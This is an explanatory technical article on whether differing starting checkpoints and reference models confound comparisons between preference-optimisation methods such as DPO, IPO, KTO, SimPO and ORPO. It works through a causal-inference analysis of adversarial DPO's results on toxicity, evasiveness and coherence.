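# Does a fine-tuned reference model confound comparisons between preference-optimisation methods?

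## What are the starting checkpoint, the reference model and the preference method?

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from comparisons between a better and a worse response to the same prompt. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Dozens of variants have followed, and a paper that proposes one usually reports its scores next to DPO's. Each method begins from a saved model, called the starting checkpoint, which has already had a good deal of training. If two methods begin from different checkpoints, a gap between their scores may come from the methods, the checkpoints or both, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Adversarial DPO is the clearest case, because its recipe first fine-tunes the model on toxic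 dialogue.

In *Lecture 6* of his post-training course, Lambert says that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he does not back it with a controlled experiment in the lecture. DPO is still in use, and Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the open models whose makers applied it after fine-tuning.

### From a pretrained model to preference training

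Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses, often answers to instructions, before the final stage, preference training.

Preference optimisation trains a model on preference pairs. Each contains a prompt x, a preferred or "chosen" response y_w, and a dispreferred or "rejected" response y_l (w and l stand for "winning" and "losing"). For the prompt "How do I descale a kettle?", the chosen response might explain how to use vinegar, and the rejected one might advise buying a new kettle.

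A language model assigns every possible response a probability, written π(y|x). As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, this is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products are minute, so the losses below work with their logarithms, which add up token by token. The difference between the two log-probabilities in a pair is the margin:

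m = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

Suppose a model gives the vinegar answer a log-probability of −40 and the new-kettle answer −42. The margin is 2, so the model is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to produce the vinegar answer as the new-kettle answer. A negative margin would mean the model favours the rejected response.

### The objective behind DPO

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that older pipeline, developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with a high reward r(x,y). Left alone, this process can run into odd text that happens to fool the reward model. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref:

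maximise: average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the model being trained, θ is its adjustable weights, and the average is over prompts from the dataset and responses that π_θ generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π_θ, and is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises π_θ for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues justify this penalty by saying that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and that without the penalty π_θ may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

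The DPO loss follows in four steps.

1. The objective has an exact solution, π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). This is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models: r(x,y) = β · log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).
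3. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This matters because nobody can compute Z(x) in practice: it is a sum over all possible responses.
4. With the trainable model π_θ in the place of π_opt, the loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the judge's actual choice:

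L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Regrouping the four log-probabilities gives a shorter form, which is also how Lambert's sample code computes it:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · (m_θ − m_ref) )

The loss depends on how far the trained model's margin has moved from the reference model's margin. For the kettle pair, m_ref = 2 and β = 0.1. At the start of training, the trained model is identical to the reference, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the margin to 7, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), about 0.47. If the reference had instead favoured the wrong answer by 8, the same trained model would have a loss of about 0.20.

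A large β keeps the model near the reference because a small shift in the margin is enough to satisfy the loss. At β = 0.5, a shift of 2 moves the argument of σ to 1, whereas at β = 0.1 the same change requires a shift of 10. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, so both probabilities can still rise or fall. Lambert describes a common result, in which the margin widens while the chosen response becomes less likely.

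### Four other losses

The variants that matter most for the comparisons ahead are IPO (identity preference optimisation), KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), SimPO (simple preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation). *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists their losses side by side, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sorts them by whether they need a reference model. In the table, a(y) is the average log-probability per token that the trained model gives a response y, R(y) is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and odds(y) is p/(1 − p), where p = exp(a(y)).

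| Method | Loss for one example | Reference model? | Prior SFT stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(m_θ − m_ref)) | Yes | Yes |
| IPO | (m_θ − m_ref − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | Yes, in usual practice |
| KTO | good response: λ_D(1 − σ(β(R(y) − z₀))); bad response: λ_U(1 − σ(β(z₀ − R(y)))) | Yes | Optional for strong enough models |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(a(y_w) − a(y_l)) − γ) | No | Yes, in usual practice |
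| ORPO | −a(y_w) − λ · log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)) | No | No: the first term is SFT |

IPO addresses a weakness in DPO. The DPO loss never quite reaches zero, so when the preferences in the data are nearly unanimous, training can keep widening the margin and the penalty on drift can become ineffective. IPO sets a target margin and penalises overshooting it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the ideal IPO model has a margin exactly 1/(2τ) above the reference margin, whatever the reference margin is. Papers scale the loss differently, which matters when comparing their parameter values. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies the margins by the parameter and subtracts ½, which leaves the target unchanged. Raheja and Pochhi subtract 1 instead, so the same parameter value gives a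 target twice as large.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train on individual responses labelled good or bad, so they don't need preference pairs. The constants λ_D and λ_U weight the good and bad responses, and z₀ is a running estimate of the KL divergence from the reference. The researchers also tested whether SFT is necessary. On Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO applied directly to the pretrained model was competitive with SFT followed by KTO. With DPO and no SFT, responses grew much longer, and the models rambled and made up entire conversations. Methods therefore differ in how much they need SFT, which makes a fair common starting point hard to choose.

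SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, without comparing it to a reference model, and requires the chosen response to lead the rejected one by a margin γ. Its β only scales the score and no longer controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. Meng and colleagues recommend β values between 2.0 and 2.5, while the default for KTO is 0.1, but these values aren't comparable because β does different things in the two methods.

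ORPO is a one-stage method that adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so a single run from a base model does both fine-tuning and preference optimisation. To motivate this, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses only and found that the log-probability of rejected responses rose too. Fine-tuning had taught the model the general style of dialogue, both good and bad. The preference term raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

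### One checkpoint, two jobs

Ordinary DPO uses the SFT checkpoint both as the initial weights of the model being trained and, in a frozen copy, as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues did this because in their standard pipeline the SFT model also wrote the responses that people compared. When a dataset comes from elsewhere and its SFT model is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using that instead.

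The loss does not require the starting checkpoint and the reference model to be the same. The reference enters only through two log-probabilities per pair, and since it never changes, developers can compute these once, store them and unload the model, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. The stored numbers could also come from another checkpoint. Training would then start from one model's abilities and habits, while the loss measured progress against another model's margins. Pairs would also no longer all start at a loss of log 2. Before the first update, some would have a lower loss, as if already partly learned, and others a higher one.

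SimPO and ORPO drop the frozen reference model but still depend on the starting checkpoint for their initial weights. Although SimPO has no penalty on drift, Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence between the trained model and the SFT model it started from. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. The trained model stays close to its starting checkpoint, and many of its abilities were already present there.

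A model labelled an "SFT checkpoint" may also have had training beyond SFT. Meng and colleagues started half of their set-ups from publicly released instruction-tuned models, and they say they do not know whether the developers had applied SFT alone or the full RLHF pipeline.

### Control tokens

A starting checkpoint may also have had more unusual training, such as training with control tokens. A control token is a marker that developers insert into training text so that the model learns to associate it with a certain kind of writing. Including the marker at generation time then prompts the model to produce that kind of writing. *CTRL* (2019) describes an early model of this type, trained with a control code in front of every text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues based the markers on a quality score.

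One harmless task for this technique was writing Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) puts a "good" marker before each line of code whose score reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others. The model trains on both tidy and untidy code and learns to write both. To get tidy code, the user starts the output with the "good" marker and blocks the "bad" one.

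Any starting checkpoint built this way retains what it learned from the bad examples and associates it with their marker. The same work conjectures that text with no marker is unfamiliar to such a model. If so, the margins computed from the checkpoint, and hence its behaviour as a reference model, depend on whether the prompt includes the marker.

### The length-controlled win rate

Many comparisons in later sections use AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test with 805 prompts. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt. A judge model, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. The test therefore compares two preference methods only indirectly, through their models' win rates against the same baseline.

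The judge tends to pick longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, and its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, then set the length term to zero and recompute the average. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which suggests that some of their earlier gains came from length alone. Changing the instruction still moves the win rate by about ten points, so a lead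 of a point or two on this measure is weak evidence by itself.

The KTO paper reports the measure for KTO from several starting checkpoints, all trained on the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback. Llama-3 8B scored 11.25% when KTO began from the pretrained model, 10.59% when SFT came first, and 18.86% when KTO began from the released Instruct version. The runs used different values of β because Ethayarajh and colleagues were listing recommended settings for each start, so the seven or eight extra points from the Instruct version are only a rough estimate of what the checkpoint contributed.

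## When does a different starting checkpoint confound a comparison?

To measure what a starting checkpoint contributes, let Y(method, start) be the score a method reaches from a given starting checkpoint, averaged over training runs with different random seeds. Everything else stays the same, including the test and, for now, the preference data and training settings.

The notation comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under different interventions. In *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, Y with the superscripts a and e stands for the outcome a patient would have if an investigator set one treatment to a and another to e. Although a patient can take only one combination of treatments, a developer with enough computing power can train a model with every combination of method and checkpoint, so outcomes in this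 field are missing mostly because computing power is expensive.

### Splitting the gap between two scores

Suppose a paper proposes method B and reports that it scores 70, against 60 for an older method, A. B began from checkpoint s2 and A from checkpoint s1. Adding and subtracting Y(A, s2), the score A would have reached from B's checkpoint, splits the gap in two:

Y(B, s2) − Y(A, s1) = [Y(B, s2) − Y(A, s2)] + [Y(A, s2) − Y(A, s1)]

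The left-hand bracket compares two methods from the same checkpoint, so it is the method effect at s2. The right-hand bracket compares two checkpoints under the same method, so it is the effect of the starting checkpoint under A. The numbers in this example are invented. If A scores 68 from s2, the method effect is 2 points and the starting checkpoint accounts for the other 8. Crediting B with the whole 10-point gap would overstate its advantage fivefold.

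The two published scores don't determine the 68. A could equally have scored 75 from s2, in which case B would be 5 points worse than A from that checkpoint. Estimating a treatment's effect within a group requires both treated and untreated members of that group, a condition that *Causal Inference* calls positivity. This comparison doesn't meet it, because A was used only from s1 and B only from s2. Repeating those two runs would make the estimate of the 10-point gap more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the checkpoint. That requires training A from s2 or B from s1.

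Suppose someone does both, and B scores 61 from s1.

| | From s1 | From s2 | Effect of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| Method B | 61 | 70 | 9 |
| Method effect (B − A) | 1 | 2 | |

The method effect is now 1 point from s1 and 2 points from s2. This 1-point difference is an interaction, and it makes the split between start and method depend on the checkpoint at which we switch methods. Switching from A to B at s2 gives 8 points for the start and 2 for the method, while switching at s1 gives 9 and 1. Both splits are correct, so the start's contribution has no single value, although in this example the method's share is small either way.

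### Confounding and interaction

*Causal Inference* defines confounding as bias due to common causes of the treatment and the outcome. In one of its examples, people who exercise may also be less likely to smoke, because the same personality and social factors influence both habits. Comparing mortality between people who do and don't exercise then mixes the effect of exercise with the effect of smoking.

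A comparison of training recipes can have the same structure. The choice of recipe determines both the loss function and the starting checkpoint, and the checkpoint affects the score. If two losses were equally good, the one with the better checkpoint would score higher. A different starting checkpoint therefore confounds a comparison when the aim is to estimate the method's effect and changing the checkpoint alone would change the score.

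Researchers also use "confound" more loosely. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) describes a "confounding role" for the reference model in DPO, meaning that it affects the results in ways people tend to overlook. In the textbook sense, a reference model does not confound a comparison if every method uses the same one.

Starting both methods from the same checkpoint removes this confounding, but the gap between them can still depend on which checkpoint is used (an interaction). In the invented example, B beats A by 1 point when both start from s1 and by 2 points when both start from s2, and neither comparison is biased. The ranking could also reverse. If B scored 57 from s1 instead of 61, it would lose to A by 3 points there and still win by 2 from s2. Two teams using different checkpoints could then publish opposite rankings, each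 correct for its own checkpoint.

Hernán and Robins give a medical example of this, in which a heart transplant doubles the risk of high blood pressure for patients in a non-critical condition and halves it for those in a critical condition. The ratio of risks with and without a transplant is 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 or 0.8, depending on which patients an analyst studies, and each figure is correct for those patients.

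Preference methods show signs of a similar pattern. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), DPO without prior SFT often failed to beat a large model trained with SFT alone, while ORPO seemed to depend less on an SFT start. If so, the gap between DPO and ORPO should change when both begin from an SFT checkpoint. The paper's description is qualitative, so we can't estimate the size of that change from it.

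VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, notes that an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another. Suppose that from a toxic checkpoint, 20% of responses are toxic after training with A and 10% after B, and that from a cleaner checkpoint the figures are 2% and 1%. Measured as a difference, B's advantage falls from 10 percentage points to 1, which is a large interaction. Measured as a ratio, there is no interaction, because B's rate is half of A's from both checkpoints. Anyone who claims that a method works better from some checkpoints should state which scale they are using.

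VanderWeele also separates interaction, which concerns two interventions, from effect modification, where one intervention has different effects in different groups. In his example, a blood-pressure drug's effect varies with hair colour because hair colour is a proxy for genotype, so changing someone's hair colour would not change the drug's effect. Comparisons across publicly released checkpoints have a similar problem, because the checkpoints may differ in architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning data all at once. If B beats A from only one checkpoint, the result is useful to anyone planning to start from that checkpoint, but it does not show which feature of the checkpoint is responsible. To find out, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for instance by adding toxic dialogue to otherwise identical SFT data.

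### How the starting checkpoint reaches the score

The starting checkpoint can affect a reported score by at least five routes.

1. The initial weights carry over the checkpoint's knowledge, style and faults, whatever the method.
2. Where the loss has a reference term, the checkpoint usually supplies that too, as in the experiments in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), so replacing the SFT model changes both at once. Liu, Liu and Cohan argue that the reference may also limit performance, since the loss penalises departures from the very model that training is supposed to improve.
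3. The checkpoint may write the preference data. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, describes sampling eight responses per query from the SFT model to make DPO's pairs. ORPO's pairs typically come from a larger teacher model. Comparing the two usual recipes therefore means comparing two datasets as well as two losses.
4. Developers may have tuned the hyperparameters for one checkpoint and kept them for another.
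5. Papers may report scores as changes from the checkpoint, which makes the starting score part of the result.

Liu, Liu and Cohan found that the best β for DPO can differ between starting checkpoints. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with DPO on UltraFeedback, one based on Mistral and one called Tulu 2, and varied β. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral model scored 7.57 before DPO and 16.25 at its best β, 0.01. Tulu 2 scored 8.50 before DPO and 10.46 at its best β, 0.02. At β = 0.01, Tulu 2 scored only 7.86, and at 0.005 its output degenerated. A developer who tuned β on Mistral and reused it on Tulu 2 would conclude that DPO makes Tulu 2 slightly worse. Tuning can also change the ranking of methods. With the best β, DPO outperformed ORPO, whereas earlier work had reported the opposite.

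In Kim and Lee's *Adversarial DPO* (2024), different starting checkpoints confound the comparison in several ways at once. Their method adds a penalty on toxic responses to the DPO loss. They trained separate SFT models for DPO and adversarial DPO, and had the model being trained write its own preference data, with two ordinary responses per dialogue plus a toxic one for the adversarial version. They also chose the settings by method, using β = 0.9 and two epochs (passes through the data) for DPO, and β = 0.3 and four epochs for adversarial DPO. They also trained DPO from the adversarial method's checkpoint, but list only one best setting for DPO, so it is unclear whether they retuned it for that checkpoint.

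Because of these routes, "train A from s2" is an incomplete instruction. The developer could keep the preference pairs generated with s1 or use s2 to generate new ones. Keeping them isolates the effect of the initial weights and the reference term, while generating new ones also includes the effect of the data. The developer could also keep A's old β or search for a better one. *Causal Inference* stresses that an effect has a clear meaning only when the intervention does, and here each choice defines a slightly different Y(A, s2). A paper that reports a matched start therefore needs to specify which routes it matched.

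### Why subtracting the starting score does not repair the comparison

An obvious remedy is to measure each checkpoint before preference training and compare the gains. Write Y₀(s) for the score of checkpoint s before this training. The difference between the two gains is:

[Y(B, s2) − Y₀(s2)] − [Y(A, s1) − Y₀(s1)] = method effect at s2 + [Y(A, s2) − Y(A, s1)] − [Y₀(s2) − Y₀(s1)]

When methods A and B start from different checkpoints, the difference between their gains equals the method effect only if training both checkpoints with A would leave the gap between them unchanged. A checkpoint that starts 12 points ahead would have to stay exactly 12 points ahead, and there is no general reason to expect this.

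Suppose that s1 scores 40 before preference training and s2 scores 52. With the same invented final scores as before, A gains 20 points from s1 and B gains 18 from s2. A's gain is 2 points larger, even though B beats A from either checkpoint. Subtracting the starting scores removes s2's full 12-point head start, but only 8 points of it would have remained after training with A.

Limits on the score make this kind of shrinkage likely. A model that starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, however good the method is. Similarly, a model that starts with 4% toxic responses can improve by at most 4 percentage points. When scores are close to either limit, the model with the worse start has more room to improve.

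The problem is most serious when a recipe deliberately makes the starting checkpoint worse. Suppose A starts from an ordinary SFT model that gives toxic responses 5% of the time, while B's recipe adds toxic dialogue to fine-tuning and produces a starting model with a rate of 15%. If preference training brings both to 1%, the toxicity rate falls by 4 points with A and 14 with B, even though the final rates are the same. B's extra 10 points are all toxicity that its own fine-tuning stage added. Using ratios doesn't fix this, because the reduction is fivefold for A and fifteenfold for B.

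Kim and Lee describe such a case. On a test designed to provoke unsafe replies, their toxic SFT model gave toxic responses 13.3% of the time and their non-toxic one 4.7%. They report a nearly tenfold reduction, measured from the 13.3%.

Medical researchers have debated for decades whether to compare treatments by subtracting starting values from final ones. Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, simulated the effect of waist circumference on later insulin levels under eight sets of causal assumptions. They found that comparing changes gave a meaningful estimate only when the starting level of the outcome was unrelated to the treatment, as it would be in a large randomised trial. Otherwise the result could differ greatly from the true effect and even have the opposite sign. When two preference-optimisation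 methods start from different checkpoints, the starting score is likewise related to the method. When they start from the same checkpoint, the starting score cancels and the difference in gains equals the difference in final scores.

Choosing two different checkpoints with equal starting scores is a weaker fix, because they could still assign very different margins to the preference pairs, generate different training responses or need different values of β.

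### When different starts are appropriate

Someone choosing whether to run A's recipe or B's from start to finish has good reason to ignore this concern. They need the recipe effect, Y(B, s2) − Y(A, s1), which is 10 points in the example. Hernán and Robins advise researchers to describe the randomised experiment that would answer their question. Here, that experiment would assign whole recipes, including the fine-tuning stage. Starting B from s1 would give a 1-point advantage for a pipeline that nobody intends to use.

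The analysis by Tennant and colleagues supports this reading. When a treatment affects the starting level, and the starting level affects the final outcome, the treatment's total effect includes the part that passes through the starting level. To estimate that total effect, they recommend comparing final outcomes without adjusting for the starting level. A fine-tuning stage that belongs to a recipe fits this description, because the recipe works partly through it.

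Some methods also need a particular starting checkpoint. Adversarial DPO's loss uses the probabilities that the starting checkpoint gives when prompted with the toxic control token. An ordinary SFT model has never seen that token, so the extra loss term would not serve its purpose if training started there. DPO can start from either checkpoint, so a matched comparison is possible from the toxic one. Kim and Lee acknowledge that comparing the methods from differently fine-tuned models may not be entirely fair, so they also ran DPO from the toxic checkpoint.

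The comparison is confounded when it credits the effect of the whole recipe to the loss function. A developer who already has s1 and reads that B is 10 points better would gain only 1 point by replacing just the loss.

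## How much of adversarial DPO's advantage came from its starting model?

Adversarial DPO produced a chatbot that dodged far fewer questions than one trained with DPO. On a test of provocative prompts, about two-thirds of that improvement was associated with the starting checkpoint. This estimate relies on an extra run in which Kim and Lee ran DPO from the toxic checkpoint, and it is approximate because the runs differ in other ways.

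They wanted to make the model less toxic without making it evasive. They hypothesised that a model learns more from toxic responses it could plausibly write itself than from those it would be unlikely to write, so they first trained the model to write toxic responses on request.

### The two starting checkpoints

All the runs use the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The clean checkpoint comes from two epochs of SFT on Anthropic's dialogues between people and an AI assistant. The toxic checkpoint's SFT data also includes 8,000 conversations that end in an unsafe chatbot reply, each with a toxic control token.

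Those conversations come from Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a dataset that Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) built in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with chatbots, tried to goad them into unsafe replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The dataset has only 5,784 conversations, so to get 8,000 examples Kim and Lee must have cut some conversations at more than one unsafe reply, which means some of the examples overlap.

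The two checkpoints probably differ in more than toxicity. Kim and Lee used about 16,000 Anthropic dialogues and report using 40% for SFT. If that means 40% of the 16,000, the clean checkpoint was trained on about 6,400 dialogues and the toxic one on about 14,400. The added data may also differ in style, because the BAD chatbots chat casually, whereas Anthropic's data comes from an assistant. Xu and colleagues' base chatbot had been fine-tuned on Blended Skill Talk (BST), a set of casual conversations that Kim and Lee later used as a test. If that chatbot wrote some of the BAD replies, the toxic checkpoint had been trained on a style close to the test's.

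Xu and colleagues had also tried control tokens, marking every training example as safe or unsafe and then requesting safe replies. Kim and Lee mark only the toxic dialogues and leave the token out in normal use. The toxic checkpoint still gave toxic replies to provocative prompts nearly three times as often as the clean one. Kim and Lee warn that users could trigger this behaviour by accident and advise monitoring such a model before deployment.

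### Preference data from the model itself

Kim and Lee made the preference data from the remaining 60% of the Anthropic dialogues, in three steps.

1. They removed the assistant's last reply and had the model write two new ones, at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5. A higher temperature makes the output more varied.
2. For adversarial DPO, they added the control token and generated a toxic reply at a temperature of 1.5.
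3. Llama 2 13B-chat picked the better of the two ordinary replies. If it judged both good or both bad, they dropped the example.

The labelling prompt gives preference to the reply that is coherent, helpful, not toxic and not evasive, and to the shorter one in a tie. In a sample from Kim and Lee, a user asks how to make crystal meth. The chosen reply refuses because it is illegal. The rejected one offers to help but asks for more explanation, and the toxic one offers to talk about psychedelic drugs.

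The clean and toxic checkpoints therefore lead to different preference pairs, and perhaps different numbers of them, because the labeller could reject more from one checkpoint than the other.

### A loss with two reference models

Adversarial DPO adds a second comparison to the DPO loss. Let y_t be the toxic response, and let n be the log-probability a model gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the toxic one:

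n = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_t|x)

With the margin m between the chosen and rejected responses defined as before, Kim and Lee's loss for one example simplifies to:

L = −log σ( β · (m_θ − m_ref) + γ · (n_θ − n_tox) )

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second has the same form, but it compares the chosen response with the toxic one and uses a different reference, π_tox, which is the frozen starting checkpoint with the control token in its prompt. So π_ref and π_tox share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. The parameter γ scales the second term and was 0.2 in the best run.

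The derivation in Kim and Lee's appendix gives the second term the opposite sign to the formula above. That sign would reward toxic responses, but Kim and Lee write in the main text that training should make such responses less likely, so the appendix probably contains a sign error.

The second reference changes how training begins. The first term starts at zero, as in ordinary DPO, but the second should start above zero because the control token makes toxic responses more likely under π_tox.

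In an invented example, the starting checkpoint without the token gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the toxic one −50, so n_θ = 10. With the token, the values are −48 and −42, so n_tox = −6. The second term is then 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, and the loss starts at 0.04 instead of DPO's 0.69.

This also affects the ordinary pair, because both terms are inside the same σ. If u is their sum, the gradient for an example is proportional to σ(−u), which is 0.5 when u = 0 and about 0.04 when u = 3.2. An example whose loss is already low therefore has little influence on the weights. Common optimisers rescale their updates and would offset part of this, but adversarial DPO might still stay closer to its starting checkpoint than DPO does, simply because many examples begin with a low loss. Kim and Lee don't report the starting values of n_θ and n_tox, so the size of this effect is unknown.

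### The results

Kim and Lee tested the models on 772 prompts from BAD and an unstated number from BST. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was coherent, evasive or toxic. All figures are percentages of replies, and lower is better except for coherence.

| Training | BAD: coherent | BAD: evasive | BAD: toxic | BST: coherent | BST: evasive | BST: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original Anthropic replies | 80.6 | 47.5 | 3.2 | – | – | – |
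| SFT, clean checkpoint | 86.0 | 35.1 | 4.7 | 91.3 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| SFT, toxic checkpoint | 73.8 | 31.7 | 13.3 | 98.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| DPO from the clean checkpoint | 91.5 | 56.0 | 0.1 | 81.5 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| DPO from the toxic checkpoint | 89.8 | 41.5 | 0.2 | 87.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial DPO from the toxic checkpoint | 92.6 | 33.9 | 1.2 | 98.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

With the standard recipes, DPO's evasiveness on BAD is 56.0% and adversarial DPO's is 33.9%, a gap of 22.1 points. Starting DPO from the toxic checkpoint lowers its evasiveness to 41.5%. The change of starting model therefore accounts for 14.5 points of the gap, and switching from DPO to adversarial DPO at that checkpoint accounts for the other 7.6. The table below shows the same breakdown for the other measures, with positive numbers favouring adversarial DPO's recipe.

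| Measure | Whole gap | Change of start, with DPO | Change of method, from the toxic start | Start's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD evasiveness | 22.1 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 66% |
| BAD coherence | 1.1 | −1.7 | 2.8 | – |
| BAD toxicity | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | – |
| BST evasiveness | 21.0 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 61% |
| BST coherence | 16.5 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 38% |

The starting model accounts for most of the improvement in evasiveness on both tests, but for well under half of the improvement in coherence on BST. On BAD, starting from the toxic model slightly lowers DPO's coherence.

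The shares also depend on the scale. Evasiveness on BST falls by a factor of 2.2 when the starting model changes and by a further factor of 4.0 when the method changes. On a logarithmic scale, where such factors add up, the starting model's share is 36% instead of 61%. The fourfold reduction that Kim and Lee emphasise is correct, but it applies to a rate that the toxic starting model had already more than halved. For evasiveness on BAD, the starting model has the larger share on either scale.

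Kim and Lee also compare each method with its own starting checkpoint, which makes adversarial DPO look better than it does when both methods start from the same checkpoint. DPO raised evasiveness on BAD by 20.9 points from the clean checkpoint, while adversarial DPO raised it by 2.2 points from the toxic one. This 18.7-point difference is about two and a half times the 7.6-point difference when both methods start from the toxic checkpoint, where DPO raised evasiveness by only 9.8 points. Subtracting the starting scores removes only a small part of the difference that the start makes, because the two checkpoints differed by 3.4 points before DPO and by 14.5 points after it.

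### Ordinary conversation

The BST results need a different reading because the toxic checkpoint was already coherent 98.5% of the time and evasive only 2.2% of the time before any preference training. Adversarial DPO made each figure worse by half a point, while DPO from the same checkpoint lowered coherence by 10.8 points and raised evasiveness by 8.7.

Adversarial DPO therefore did better than DPO on this test because it worsened the model's scores less. The model had its best scores before any preference training. Preference training was still worth doing for the BAD prompts, where adversarial DPO raised coherence from 73.8% to 92.6% and cut toxicity sharply. These gains show that the method changed the model, so a failure to learn can't explain its small effect on BST.

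Kim and Lee attribute DPO's damage to ambiguous preference data. They argue that when it is unclear why one reply is preferred to another, an evasive answer is a safe way to earn a moderate reward, whereas toxic responses make it clearer what to avoid. This is plausible, but a model that moved less from its starting checkpoint would produce the same pattern on BST.

Their training measurements fit the idea that adversarial DPO moved less from its starting model. For the best models, they report a "KL divergence" on the chosen responses of −2.0 for DPO and 0.06 for adversarial DPO. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so these are presumably averages of log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x). If so, DPO made a typical chosen response about 7.4 times less likely than it was under the reference model, while adversarial DPO left its probability almost unchanged. The measurement doesn't show whether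 the toxic responses or the lower effective pressure on the weights caused the difference.

### Toxicity

Adversarial DPO did worse than DPO on the problem it was designed to solve. Its toxicity rate on BAD fell from 13.3% to 1.2%, but DPO reached 0.2% from the same checkpoint and 0.1% from the clean one. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method remains slightly more toxic than DPO. (Their text puts all its toxicity rates below 1%, which doesn't match the 1.2% in their table.)

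The reduction would be about fourfold instead of elevenfold if measured from the clean checkpoint's 4.7%. The case for adversarial DPO therefore rests on accepting about one more toxic reply per hundred provocative prompts in exchange for fewer evasive replies.

The table does not measure whether the trained model still writes toxic replies when given the control token. Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO describes research suggesting that DPO teaches a model to bypass harmful behaviour learned in pretraining without removing it. If the same holds for behaviour learned in SFT, starting from the toxic checkpoint could carry a risk that starting from the clean one does not.

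### Sampling error and judging error

With 772 prompts, chance alone produces noticeable differences between models. The standard error of a percentage p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.8 points for 41.5% and 1.7 points for 33.9%. If all the replies were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.8 to 12.4 points for the 7.6-point method effect on BAD evasiveness, and about 9.6 to 19.4 points for the 14.5-point start effect. The start's share of the gap would be between 46% and 85%, so "about two-thirds" is a loose estimate, though the start probably contributes at least as much as the method.

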